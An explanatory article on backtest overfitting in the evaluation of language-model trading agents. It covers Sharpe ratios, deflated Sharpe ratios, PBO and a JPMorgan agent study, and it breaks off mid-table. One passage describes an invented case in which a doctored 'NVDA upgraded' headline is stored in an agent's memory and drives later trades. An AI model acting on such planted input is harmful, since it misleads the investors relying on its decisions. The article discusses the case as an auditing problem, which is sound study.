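# Backtest overfitting and the evaluation of AI agents in historical simulations

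## What is a backtest, and how is an AI agent put through one?

A backtest, also called a historical simulation, simulates how an investment strategy would have performed over some past period. The tester takes historical prices, applies the strategy day by day as if the future were still unknown, and adds up the gains and losses. Investors usually backtest a strategy before putting real money into it. The best-known weakness of this method is backtest overfitting, in which the tester tries many strategies, picks the one that did best on past data, and mistakes luck for skill.

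Researchers now backtest AI agents in the same way. An agent here is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The program passes market data and news to the model, gets back a decision, and carries it out. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of the field, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) date the first complete trading agents of this kind to about 2022. By the end of September 2026 they had collected 80 studies in which an agent issued trades or portfolio weights and researchers scored the outcome. Most of what follows is about how far anyone can rely on such a score.

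### The vocabulary of a backtest

In-sample data are the data a tester used to choose a strategy, and out-of-sample data are data that played no part in the choice. Suppose a tester compares twenty prompts on data from 2006 to 2015, keeps the best, and runs it once on data from 2016 to 2025. The first decade is in-sample and the second is out-of-sample. If the tester dislikes the second result, rewrites the prompt and runs it again, the second decade becomes in-sample too.

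A trial is any configuration whose result someone saw before choosing which result to report. Configurations may differ in strategy, prompt, model, stock list or period, or only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes when it answers. Twenty prompts, each tested on three models, make sixty trials, whether or not the write-up mentions them.

The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966:

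Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility of returns

The risk-free rate is what an investor earns on a safe asset such as US Treasury bills, and volatility is the standard deviation of the returns above that rate. A portfolio that earns 9% a year with 12% volatility, while bills pay 3%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Ratios here are yearly unless stated otherwise, and a monthly ratio is converted to a yearly one by multiplying it by the square root of 12. From 1976 to 2017, the US stock market had a ratio of 0.49, and Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, had 0.79. The yearly ratio times the square root of the number of years gives the t-statistic, which is how many standard errors the average return above the risk-free rate is from zero. Researchers commonly look for a t-statistic of about 2, and a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen years of returns to reach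 it.

A good ratio can come from merely owning the right market at the right time, so analysts split a return into exposure and alpha. Exposure is the part that comes from holding the market or a known style, such as cheap stocks or technology stocks. Alpha is what remains. In the simplest version,

return above the risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return above the risk-free rate) + noise

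where beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. If the market beats Treasury bills by 20% in a year, an agent with a beta of 1.3 should beat them by 26% with no skill at all. Should it beat them by 27%, the alpha is at most one point, and some of that point may be noise.

A language model's training cutoff is the date its training text ends. Traditional trading rules have no equivalent. Vendors publish only approximate cutoffs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit called HindsightBench that put the actual cutoffs of 2026 models three to six months earlier than the vendors stated. A language model retains information about 2008 from its training text, while a rule such as "buy when the price rises above its 200-day average" contains none. This undermines the older distinction between in-sample and out-of-sample data, because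 a decade that is out-of-sample for the tester can still be covered by the model's training text.

### One decision, step by step

Xia and colleagues divide a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the market's response feeding back into the next round. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how each part contributes to a single decision.

The simulated date is Tuesday, 14 March 2017, after the close. The agent holds $60,000 in cash and 400 shares of one company, which closed at $100, so the portfolio is worth $100,000. The simulator assembles text for the model: prices up to that close, news time-stamped no later than that evening, the current holdings, and any notes the agent saved after earlier decisions. It sends this text to the model with an instruction to manage the portfolio. The model writes its reasoning and an order to buy 200 shares.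 Ordinary code then checks that the order is legal, for example that the agent has enough cash.

The order fills at the next open, on Wednesday morning, at $101 a share. The shares cost $20,200, and the simulator adds a trading cost of 0.1%, or $20.20, which leaves $39,779.80 in cash and 600 shares. The stock closes on Wednesday at $102, so the simulator values the portfolio at $100,979.80, a return of 0.98% for the day. The cycle then repeats with Wednesday's news.

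Small choices in the simulator can change the result substantially. If the simulator had filled the order at Tuesday's close, a price the agent had already seen, and charged no transaction costs, the same decision would have earned 1.20%. An error of that size, repeated over hundreds of trades, can make a mediocre agent look brilliant. Many studies omit such details. Of the 80 that Xia and colleagues examined, 47 report transaction costs, 47 report how orders fill, and 50 report splitting their data chronologically.

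The agent's memory adds a further complication, because an input can affect decisions long after it arrives. Ren and colleagues describe an invented case in which an agent receives a doctored headline, "NVDA upgraded", on Day 1. The agent stores the belief that the outlook for Nvidia is positive and acts on it twice, ordering 2,000 shares on Day 3 and 1,000 on Day 5. A loss on Day 9 triggers a review. A reviewer with only the Day 5 order and the agent's stated reasons would struggle to find the headline. To reconstruct the decision, the reviewer needs the time-stamped inputs, the exact version of the model and prompt, the contents of the memory, and the broker's record, among other things. Ren and colleagues found no study that keeps everything necessary.

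In an economic simulation, the agent makes a forecast instead of managing a portfolio. It receives the growth, employment and price figures that had been published by, say, March 2015, and must forecast inflation twelve months later. The tester compares the forecast with the figure later published, so there are no fills or trading costs to model. HindsightBench uses this kind of data, in monthly snapshots of the economy whose dates the tester can show, hide or shift. Because statistical offices revise their figures, the agent should see only the versions available at the time. Evidence also accumulates slowly, since a year has only twelve monthly inflation figures, compared with about 250 trading days.

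### Why anyone tests agents on the past

The main reason to use a backtest is that it saves time. An agent that rebalances once a month makes 240 decisions in twenty years, and a simulator can run them all in an afternoon for the price of the model calls. A live test, in which the agent decides before the events happen, would take twenty years.

A backtest is also repeatable, so a tester can run two agents on identical prices and news and attribute any difference in results to the agents. This is less true of language models than of fixed rules. Ren and colleagues point out that agents do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs. A single run therefore shows only one of a range of possible results, so a careful tester runs each agent several times and reports every result.

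The best argument for backtesting is probably that it can include crashes. A three-month live test in a calm market includes nothing like 2008 or March 2020, and calm markets may be where these systems look good. A commentary from the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, cites research in which portfolios built by language models did well in stable conditions but deteriorated when volatility was high, even out-of-sample. Anyone planning to trust an AI agent with their savings would want to know that in advance, and some people already do trust agents with theirs. Robinhood let customers' AI agents trade for them in May 2026 and Coinbase followed in June, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests*.

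### JPMorgan's eight agents

On 9 July 2026, JPMorgan strategists under Thomas Salopek shared a note on eight AI agents, the bank's first attempt at an agent that identifies market regimes, which are periods of broadly similar economic conditions. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* lists the regimes as Goldilocks (decent growth, low inflation), reflation, stagflation and risk-off. The agents, which ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, classified the market and then moved money between stocks and bonds, holding more stocks when growth was strong and more bonds when conditions worsened.

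The strategists compared the eight agents with two benchmarks: a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and the bank's existing regime model, which follows fixed rules. *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over the past twenty years, with lower volatility. All eight beat both benchmarks after adjustment for risk.

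An extra 0.7 points a year makes a substantial difference over two decades. If the 60/40 portfolio earned 7% a year, $100 would grow to about $387, and at 7.7% it would grow to about $441. But the gap is weaker as evidence of skill. Suppose the yearly gap between the agent and the benchmark had a standard deviation of 4 points, which is plausible for a fund that shifts between stocks and bonds. The t-statistic is then 0.7 ÷ 4 × √20, or about 0.8, well short of the usual threshold of 2. The lower volatility counts in the agent's favour, but the Chinese account doesn't include a figure for it. The 0.7 is also the result for the best of the eight. All eight beat the benchmark, but they shared a task, two model makers and a single stretch of history, so their results are far from eight independent confirmations.

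The bank's strategists cautioned that the simulations do not prove that AI can consistently beat markets, and described themselves as "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent", PYMNTS reports. *AI基金经理更厉害*, by the Chinese reporter 李, cites a sharper warning in the note against uncritically accepting overconfident AI judgements that rest on in-sample backtests.

The closest thing to a public statement about overlap between the models' training data and the test period is in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026), which reports that the researchers could not rule out that the systems had "essentially cheated". The phrase does not name a mechanism, but overlap is the obvious candidate. Neither 中财网 nor 李 gives the model versions or their training cutoffs, but this hardly matters for the main point, because any model on sale in mid-2026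 had been trained on text about nearly all of the preceding twenty years.

An agent also wouldn't need to recall much. With only stocks and bonds to choose from, a vague memory that late 2008 was a bad time to own stocks would help a lot. Holding 30% in stocks instead of 60% through a single 40% fall saves 12 points, and 0.7 points a year adds up to 14 points over two decades, before compounding. It is unknown whether any of the agents did this, and the published result would look the same either way.

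### Three separate errors

An AI agent in a backtest may already know what happened next, because its model was trained on text written after the simulated date. In a replay of January 2020, for example, it might sell airline shares because its model has read about the pandemic that soon grounded the planes. This is called training-data leakage. It can happen without any intent to cheat, and even when the simulator works correctly and shows the agent nothing dated after January. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which a model reading earnings calls from 2019 identified COVID-19 as a risk.

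A published backtest may show only the best of many runs. For example, a tester might run one prompt with fifty random seeds and publish the highest return. Picking the best run inflates the result even if the model remembers nothing about the test period, just as it would if fifty people picked stocks by rolling dice. The inflation grows with the number of trials, so readers cannot judge the result without knowing how many there were.

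The historical data may leave out companies that failed, a problem called survivorship bias. For example, if a backtest starts in 2006 but only includes companies in today's S&P 500 index, the agent can never buy Lehman Brothers, which failed in 2008. Leaving out failed companies makes every agent's results look better than they should, even those of an agent that picks stocks at random.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other two. Testing on events after the training cutoff keeps an agent from relying on memorized outcomes, but if a tester runs two hundred agents on those events and reports only the best, that result is still inflated by luck. Counting the trials and discounting the best result accordingly corrects for luck, but it doesn't add failed companies such as Lehman Brothers back into the test. A point-in-time list of companies, which shows the index as it stood on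 each past date, does include them, but a model trained on text about 2008 can still use that information to avoid them.

The errors also matter more in some tests than in others. For JPMorgan's agents, survivorship is probably a minor worry if the stock side was a broad index, since an index's recorded return includes the losses on members that later failed. Selection is a moderate worry, because the number of prompts and settings tried before the eight public agents has not been published, and memory is the serious one. For an agent that picks single stocks from a current index, the order could easily be reversed, with survivorship the most serious error and memory the least.

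## How good does the best of many worthless strategies look?

Suppose a tester backtests ten worthless strategies on one year of data and reports the best. Its annual Sharpe ratio will average about 1.57, twice the 0.79 that Berkshire Hathaway achieved over four decades. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) derived this figure in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* and showed how it changes with the number of strategies tested and the length of the backtest.

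### The expected maximum

A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck pushes its measured ratio above or below zero. Its t-statistic, the yearly ratio times the square root of the number of years, behaves like a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one such draw in 44 exceeds 2. Someone who tests N independent worthless strategies takes N draws and keeps the largest, whose average value is approximately

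E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse, which converts a probability to a level. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of draws fall below 1.28. The number e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. With ten trials the two levels are 1.28 and 1.79, so the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57.

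The formula comes from counting how many draws land above a given level. Let a be the level Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). Each draw has a 1/N chance of exceeding a, so on average one of the N draws does. Let b be the higher level Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)), which on average 1/e ≈ 0.37 draws exceed. The tail of the bell curve falls almost exponentially over short distances, so the expected number of draws above a + x(b − a) is about e^(−x). When rare, independent events have an average count of c, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−c). The chance that the largest draw stays below a + x(b − a) is therefore about exp(−e^(−x)). This is the Gumbel distribution, a standard description of the largest value in a big sample, and its mean is γ. The expected maximum is therefore about a + γ(b − a), which rearranges into the formula above.

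The approximation is slightly too high for small N (the exact average for ten draws is 1.54), and it fails for a single trial, where the exact average is zero. The table applies the approximation to backtests of different lengths.

| Independent trials (N) | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Best yearly Sharpe ratio from 5 years | Best yearly Sharpe ratio from 20 years | Years of data at which the best averages 1 |
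|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 14.9 |

The expected best score among worthless strategies rises fastest over the first few trials. Going from one trial to ten adds 1.57 standard errors, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.6. Trying even a handful of prompts and reporting the best can therefore inflate the result considerably.

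Slides by the economist Campbell Harvey show 200 simulated random series with an average return of zero (Harvey 2015, using an example from the research group AHL). The best series had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91, close to the 2.77 that the formula gives for 200 trials.

All this assumes a true Sharpe ratio of zero, which is the wrong baseline for an agent that mostly holds stocks. Pav (2026) points out in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* that if all the strategies share a positive true ratio, the inflation is added to it. For such agents, it makes more sense to apply the formula to their lead over a benchmark. JPMorgan's best agent led the 60/40 portfolio by about 0.8 standard errors, assuming the same 4-point volatility as earlier. The best of eight independent agents with no skill would lead by 1.4 to 1.5 standard errors on average. The bank's eight agents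 were surely correlated, which lowers that figure, but luck alone could clearly produce a lead of 0.8.

### How long a backtest has to be

Over y years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of 1/√y, so the best of N averages E[max]/√y. Bailey and colleagues set this equal to some target ratio S and solved for y:

minimum backtest length in years ≈ (E[max] ÷ S)², which is always less than 2 ln(N) ÷ S²

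Testing 45 independent, worthless strategies on five years of data is enough to expect a Sharpe ratio of 1 from the best one. With two years of data, seven strategies are enough. Seven yes-or-no choices in an agent's setup, such as whether it sees news or may sell short, make 128 configurations. If all 128 are worthless, the best one's Sharpe ratio over a single year averages above 2.6.

The name "minimum backtest length" is a little misleading. At that length, luck alone produces a ratio of S on average, so a tester who meets the minimum exactly has shown nothing yet. Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum as a necessary but not sufficient condition for avoiding overfitting.

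### When the winner goes on to lose money

Bailey and colleagues first simulated a case in which overfitted strategies earn nothing on average in the future, as one might expect of strategies with no skill. They generated random walks of 1,000 steps, picked the one with the best Sharpe ratio over the first 500 steps, and scored it on the last 500. Over many repetitions, the winners' Sharpe ratios ranged from 1.2 to 2.6 in-sample, centred on 1.7, and from −1.5 to 1.5 out-of-sample, centred on zero.

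The outcome is worse when performance has memory, so that unusual gains tend to reverse. The researchers modeled this in two ways. First, they shifted each path so that all paths had the same average over the full 1,000 steps. If that average is zero, a path that gains 10 in the first half must lose 10 in the second. The best path in-sample therefore becomes the worst out-of-sample, and the more the tester optimizes, the larger the later loss. The demonstration is rather artificial, because the constraint fixes the outcome in advance.

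The other simulation is more informative. It makes a strategy's cumulative profit m drift back towards a long-run level μ:

m(t) = (1 − φ) μ + φ m(t − 1) + random shock

With φ = 0.995, half of any deviation disappears after about 138 steps. Suppose the long-run level is zero and the winner stands at +40 when the tester selects it. After 138 steps its expected profit is +20, so an investor who joined then has lost 20 on average. The simulated winners again lost money out of sample, and those with the highest in-sample ratios lost the most.

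Real markets have several sources of such reversals, including crowded trades, corrections and bubbles. If a tester had compared fifty prompts on data from 1996 to 1999, the winner would probably have been the one that bought the most internet stocks, and it would have lost heavily from 2000. But the result depends on the direction of the memory. Where gains tend to continue, the winner keeps some of its lead for a while. So overfitting can lead to losses, but these simulations can't show how often it does in real markets.

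### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a score for an individual backtest. The score also corrects for returns that do not follow a bell curve:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × SR + ((kurt − 1) ÷ 4) × SR²) )

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period (per day for daily returns), and T is the number of periods. Skew measures how lopsided the returns are, and is negative for a strategy with frequent small gains and occasional large losses. Kurt is the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials. SR₀ is the hurdle, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless trials reaches on average. For a single trial the hurdle is zero.

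An agent with normally distributed returns and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 over 250 trading days has a daily ratio of 2 ÷ √250 = 0.1265. The denominator is √(1 + 0.5 × 0.1265²) = 1.004, and √(T − 1) is 15.78.

If this was the only trial, the score is Φ(0.1265 × 15.78 ÷ 1.004) = Φ(1.99), or about 0.98, so the agent passes the usual threshold of 0.95.

If the agent was the best of 100 strategies, the hurdle rises above zero. For worthless strategies V is about 1/T, or 0.004, and its square root is 0.0632. The hurdle is therefore 0.0632 × 2.53 = 0.160 per day, or 2.53 per year. The score is Φ((0.1265 − 0.160) × 15.78 ÷ 1.004) = Φ(−0.53), or about 0.30. The agent's yearly ratio of 2 is below the 2.53 that the best of 100 worthless strategies would average. The agent would have to keep up its ratio for nearly four and a half years to pass.

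The shape of the returns matters much less here. With a skew of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the single-trial score falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. The correction is larger when the ratio per period is larger, as with monthly returns.

The score is better read as a confidence level for rejecting the idea that the result is luck than as the probability that the agent is skilled. A score of 0.30 does not mean a 30% chance of skill, because that chance also depends on how common skilled agents are, which the formula leaves out. Even as a confidence level, the score is strict. To score 0.95 as the best of 100 over one year, an agent needs a ratio of about 4.2, and the chance that the best of 100 worthless strategies reaches that ratio is well under 1%. A threshold near 3.3 would be enough to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%.

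*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026), which describes a scoring product from the company Minerva, illustrates this strictness with 2,000 simulated strategy searches. About half of the searches contained one strategy with real skill. With V set to the theoretical variance, no purely lucky strategy passed the 0.95 threshold, but only 41% of the skilled ones did. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2018) defends it, arguing that investors lose money on false discoveries but only miss an opportunity when they reject a good strategy.

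Testing many strategies over a short period makes the hurdle almost impossible to clear. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 logged trials and 139 test days. Those figures give a hurdle Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of the paper's portfolios came close to it.

The formula also leaves out serial correlation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) derives an approximation for returns that are both serially correlated and non-normal.

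### Other corrections

The econometrician Halbert White published an earlier approach, the Reality Check, in 2000. It uses the strategies' own returns instead of a theoretical bell curve. The tester takes each strategy's daily lead over a benchmark and subtracts that strategy's average lead, so that no strategy has an edge. The tester then builds an artificial history by drawing blocks of days at random, using the same days for every strategy, and records how well the best one did. The tester repeats this a few thousand times, and the p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best strategy did at least as well as the real winner.

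Using the same days for every strategy preserves the correlations between them, so the tester does not need to estimate how many trials were truly independent. However, the test requires the full return series of every trial, whereas the deflated Sharpe ratio needs only a count and a variance. Pav (2019) adds in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* that the repeated resampling becomes impractical for hundreds or thousands of strategies.

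Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability fixes a weakness in White's Reality Check, which treats even a hopeless strategy as if it were as good as the benchmark. Adding many bad, volatile strategies to the search can therefore keep the Reality Check from detecting a good one. Hansen divides each strategy's lead over the benchmark by its standard error and prevents clearly bad strategies from raising the threshold for significance. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, say this makes the test better at detecting real skill. They also describe a 2005 stepwise extension by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf that identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark, not only the best.

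Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu proposed something simpler for academic finance. Researchers had already tested at least 316 factors, i.e. characteristics that supposedly explain why some stocks earn more than others, so they recommended requiring a t-statistic of at least 3.0 for a new factor instead of 2.0. For a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, that raises the data needed from 16 years to 36. The rule is attractive because nobody has to know how many trials a particular researcher ran, but for the same reason it can't adjust for a large search. The best of 1,000 worthless strategies has a t-statistic of 3.26 on average and would usually pass.

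In *Backtesting* (2015), Harvey and Liu convert the same reasoning into a "haircut", the percentage by which an investor should reduce a reported Sharpe ratio. They adjust the p-value for the number of tests, then find the Sharpe ratio that would have produced the adjusted p-value in a single test. The simplest adjustment multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. For the random series above with a ratio of 1, this raises the p-value from 0.0036 to 0.72. The t-statistic falls from 2.91 to about 0.35 and the Sharpe ratio falls to 0.12, a haircut of 88%. A t-statistic of 5 from the same 200 tests would lose only 23%. They therefore reject the custom of halving every reported ratio, which is too lenient for marginal results and too harsh for very strong ones.

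An investor may also want to estimate the winner's true ratio, not just test whether its result was luck. According to Pav, subtracting the expected maximum estimates it poorly unless all the strategies have nearly the same skill. James–Stein shrinkage did better in his simulations. It pulls each result towards the average of all trials by an amount that depends on how much of the spread is noise.

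Suppose 100 strategies, measured over one year, have yearly ratios that average 0.2, and the best has a ratio of 3.0. If the variance across strategies is 2 and noise accounts for 1, shrinkage removes about half of the winner's distance from the average and gives 1.6. Subtracting the expected maximum gives 0.47. Shrinkage was the most accurate method when true skill followed a bell curve. It did somewhat worse than subtraction when the strategies fell into two groups, good and bad, so the choice of method depends on how the tester believes skill is distributed among the strategies.

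### Correlated trials

The weakest point of the deflated Sharpe ratio is its input N, the number of independent trials, because the trials in a real search overlap. Two prompts that differ by one sentence will probably produce most of the same trades, and so will two runs of one prompt with different random seeds.

In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and by a standard single-trial test, the chance that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1%. The best of 8,800 independent trials should have had a ratio of about 1.9, but many of these rules were nearly the same bet, such as buying on day 11 and holding for four days versus buying on day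 12 and holding for three.

Correlation between strategies lowers the expected maximum. If every pair among 100 worthless strategies has a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance in their results comes from a shared component that moves them all together, and only the other half makes some look better than others. The expected maximum falls from 2.53 to 2.53 × √0.5 = 1.79, about what 16 independent trials would give.

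López de Prado and Lewis estimate this effective number by clustering. Their algorithm converts the correlation ρ between two trials into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), so that similar trials are close together. It then tries sorting the trials into different numbers of groups and keeps the grouping in which trials are closest to their own group and farthest from the others. It repeats this process on groups of below-average quality. The final number of groups replaces N. The algorithm also combines each group into a single return series, and the variance of these series' Sharpe ratios replaces V.

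The two researchers tested the algorithm on artificial sets of 20 to 160 strategies, with 1,000 random sets for each combination of size and number of groups. It often found the correct number of groups. But these sets were built to have clear groups, with high correlations within each group and low correlations between groups. When the prompts in a search vary gradually, there is no correct number of groups.

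Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, instead divides N² by the sum of all the squared correlations in the N × N table. For the 100 strategies above, this gives 10,000 ÷ 2,575, or about 4, far below the 16 that matches the expected maximum. Nikolopoulos cautions that the measure does not describe extreme values for every pattern of correlation, and it evidently fails when the strategies share a single component.

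The choice makes a large difference to the worked example, the agent with a yearly ratio of 2 over 250 days:

| Number of trials assumed | Hurdle, as a yearly Sharpe ratio | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.80 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

Someone promoting an agent could therefore choose a favourable estimate of N while disclosing every trial. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) used clustering to reduce 2,304 trials to 9. The strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 against a hurdle of 0.11 and scored 0.40. Counting all 2,304 trials as independent, with the same variance, would have raised the hurdle to about 0.25 and lowered the score to about 0.02. The strategy fails with either value of N, but a stronger one could easily have passed with N = 9 and failed with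 N = 2,304.

V has similar problems. Correlated trials have similar Sharpe ratios, so their variance is already small. A tester who measures V across the raw trials and also reduces N for correlation corrects for the same overlap twice. In simulations, Santoni and colleagues found that when V was estimated from related trials, the score ranked the skilled strategy above the lucky one in only 50% of pairs, down from 96% and no better than chance. The theoretical value, 1/T for worthless strategies, worked better, and a tester can't adjust it. These results come from one simulated setting and from a company with a product to sell.

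### Unrecorded trials

Clustering only works on trials that someone kept. Bailey and colleagues wrote in 2014 that financial researchers almost never reported N, and compared this omission to an old fraud. A manager emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and does the same with the rest. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row and don't know about the other 10,230 recipients.

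Researchers can also leave out trials without intending to deceive. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tests a rule in which the language model DeepSeek decides when to sell a stock. Earlier trials had also varied the rule for buying and the limit on holdings, but the researchers could still rerun only seven variants of the selling rule. The paper calculates V from those seven and calls the result an approximation.

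The straightforward remedy is to record trials automatically. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), every strategy that an agent proposes must go through a single program that scores and logs it, so the number of trials, N, does not depend on anyone's memory. Such a log still misses whatever the researchers tried before they switched it on.

If a published result comes without a log of trials, a reader can solve the formula for the number of trials at which the score drops below 0.95. The agent with a ratio of 2 over one year fails at two independent trials, with a score of about 0.93. An agent with a ratio of 1 over twenty years would pass with up to about 240. Even without knowing the true number of trials, a reader can often judge whether it was likely to reach the point of failure.

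## How is the probability of backtest overfitting calculated, and what does it miss?

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the configuration ranked first in-sample falls below the median of all configurations out-of-sample. It measures how well the winner keeps its rank, while the deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winner's score with what luck alone should produce. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) introduced PBO as an alternative to the usual safeguard, the holdout, in which a tester sets aside part of the data and checks the winner on it.

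### The trouble with a single holdout

Suppose a tester compares prompts on data from 2006 to 2015 and holds back 2016 to 2025. Anyone who follows markets knows that large technology companies did well in the second decade, and the tester can unintentionally write a prompt that reflects this knowledge. If the data are public, the tester may also have used them in an earlier project.

A single holdout is also noisy. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using one when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, and a weekly strategy takes about twenty years to produce that many. With a shorter holdout, a good strategy may fail or a bad one may pass, depending on which years the holdout contains. If the holdout comes from the end of the record, the tester must choose a strategy without the most recent years, which are often the most relevant.

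Their last objection is that a holdout doesn't account for the number of trials. If a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing, and the tester tries twenty of them on the same holdout, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The objection is too strong when the tester uses the holdout only once, because trials on the first decade cannot inflate the result in the second, but readers usually can't check how many times the holdout was used.

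### The procedure

The replacement is called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. It cuts the record into blocks and lets every possible half of them serve as the holdout:

1. Arrange the results in a matrix with T rows, one per period, and N columns, one per configuration. Each cell holds one configuration's profit or loss in one period.
2. Cut the rows into S blocks of equal length, where S is even.
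3. Take half of the blocks as in-sample data and the rest as out-of-sample data, in every possible way. Four blocks give 6 splits, and sixteen give 12,870.
4. In each split, find the configuration with the best in-sample performance, usually the highest Sharpe ratio.
5. Rank all N configurations on the out-of-sample data, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. The in-sample winner's relative rank is ω = rank ÷ (N + 1).
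6. Convert ω to a logit, ln(ω ÷ (1 − ω)), which is zero at the median, positive above it and negative below it.

PBO is the share of splits in which the logit is zero or less. Dividing by N + 1 instead of N keeps ω below 1, so the logit is always finite. Bailey and colleagues recommend sixteen blocks in most cases, which divides four years of daily data into quarters. Every split reuses the stored returns, so someone testing an AI agent doesn't have to pay for more model calls.

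### A worked example

The following invented example has four prompts and four blocks. Each prompt's score is its total return in percent, rather than its Sharpe ratio, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 7 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Prompt 3 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

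The six splits come out as follows, with returns listed in order from prompt 1 to prompt 4.

| In-sample blocks | In-sample returns | Winner | Out-of-sample returns | Winner's rank | ω | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9, 6, −1, 3 | Prompt 1 | 0, 4, 5, −3 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| A, C | 6, 5, 3, 0 | Prompt 1 | 3, 5, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| A, D | 8, 5, 0, −3 | Prompt 1 | 1, 5, 4, 3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
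| B, C | 1, 5, 4, 3 | Prompt 2 | 8, 5, 0, −3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| B, D | 3, 5, 1, 0 | Prompt 2 | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| C, D | 0, 4, 5, −3 | Prompt 3 | 9, 6, −1, 3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |

Three of the six logits are negative, so PBO is 50%, which is what a tester would get by choosing prompts at random. Prompt 2, the winner over the whole record, may still have value, since it made money in every block and finished above the median both times it was selected. PBO measures the reliability of picking the best performer, and here that method often picked prompt 1 because of one good block.

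The same splits also give the probability of loss, which is the share of splits in which the winner loses money out-of-sample, here one in six. It can be high even when PBO is low, if every configuration is poor. The splits can also be used to compare the winners with a random choice. The winners earned 2.2% out-of-sample on average, while a randomly chosen prompt would have earned 2.9%. Bailey and colleagues make this comparison over the whole range of outcomes, using stochastic dominance.

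Performance degradation is the slope of a line fitted to the winners' in-sample and out-of-sample results. In the example the slope is −0.74, so each extra point of in-sample return goes with about three-quarters of a point less out of sample. Bailey and colleagues read a negative slope as a sign that a model fitted too closely to the past becomes unfit for the future. But much of the slope arises because a configuration's returns in the two halves must add up to a fixed total. Prompt 1 earned 9% in total, so if it earned 8% in one half, it must have earned 1% in the other. Even a skilled configuration that won every split would show a negative slope.

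### How the method did in its own tests

Bailey and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial returns. They generated 100 random series of 1,000 days and adjusted 99 of them to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full period. They set the last one's ratio to 0, 1 or 2, then repeated the test with more series and with more days.

| Sharpe ratio of the last series | PBO, 100 series, 1,000 days | PBO, 200 series, 1,000 days | PBO, 100 series, 2,000 days |
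|---|---|---|---|
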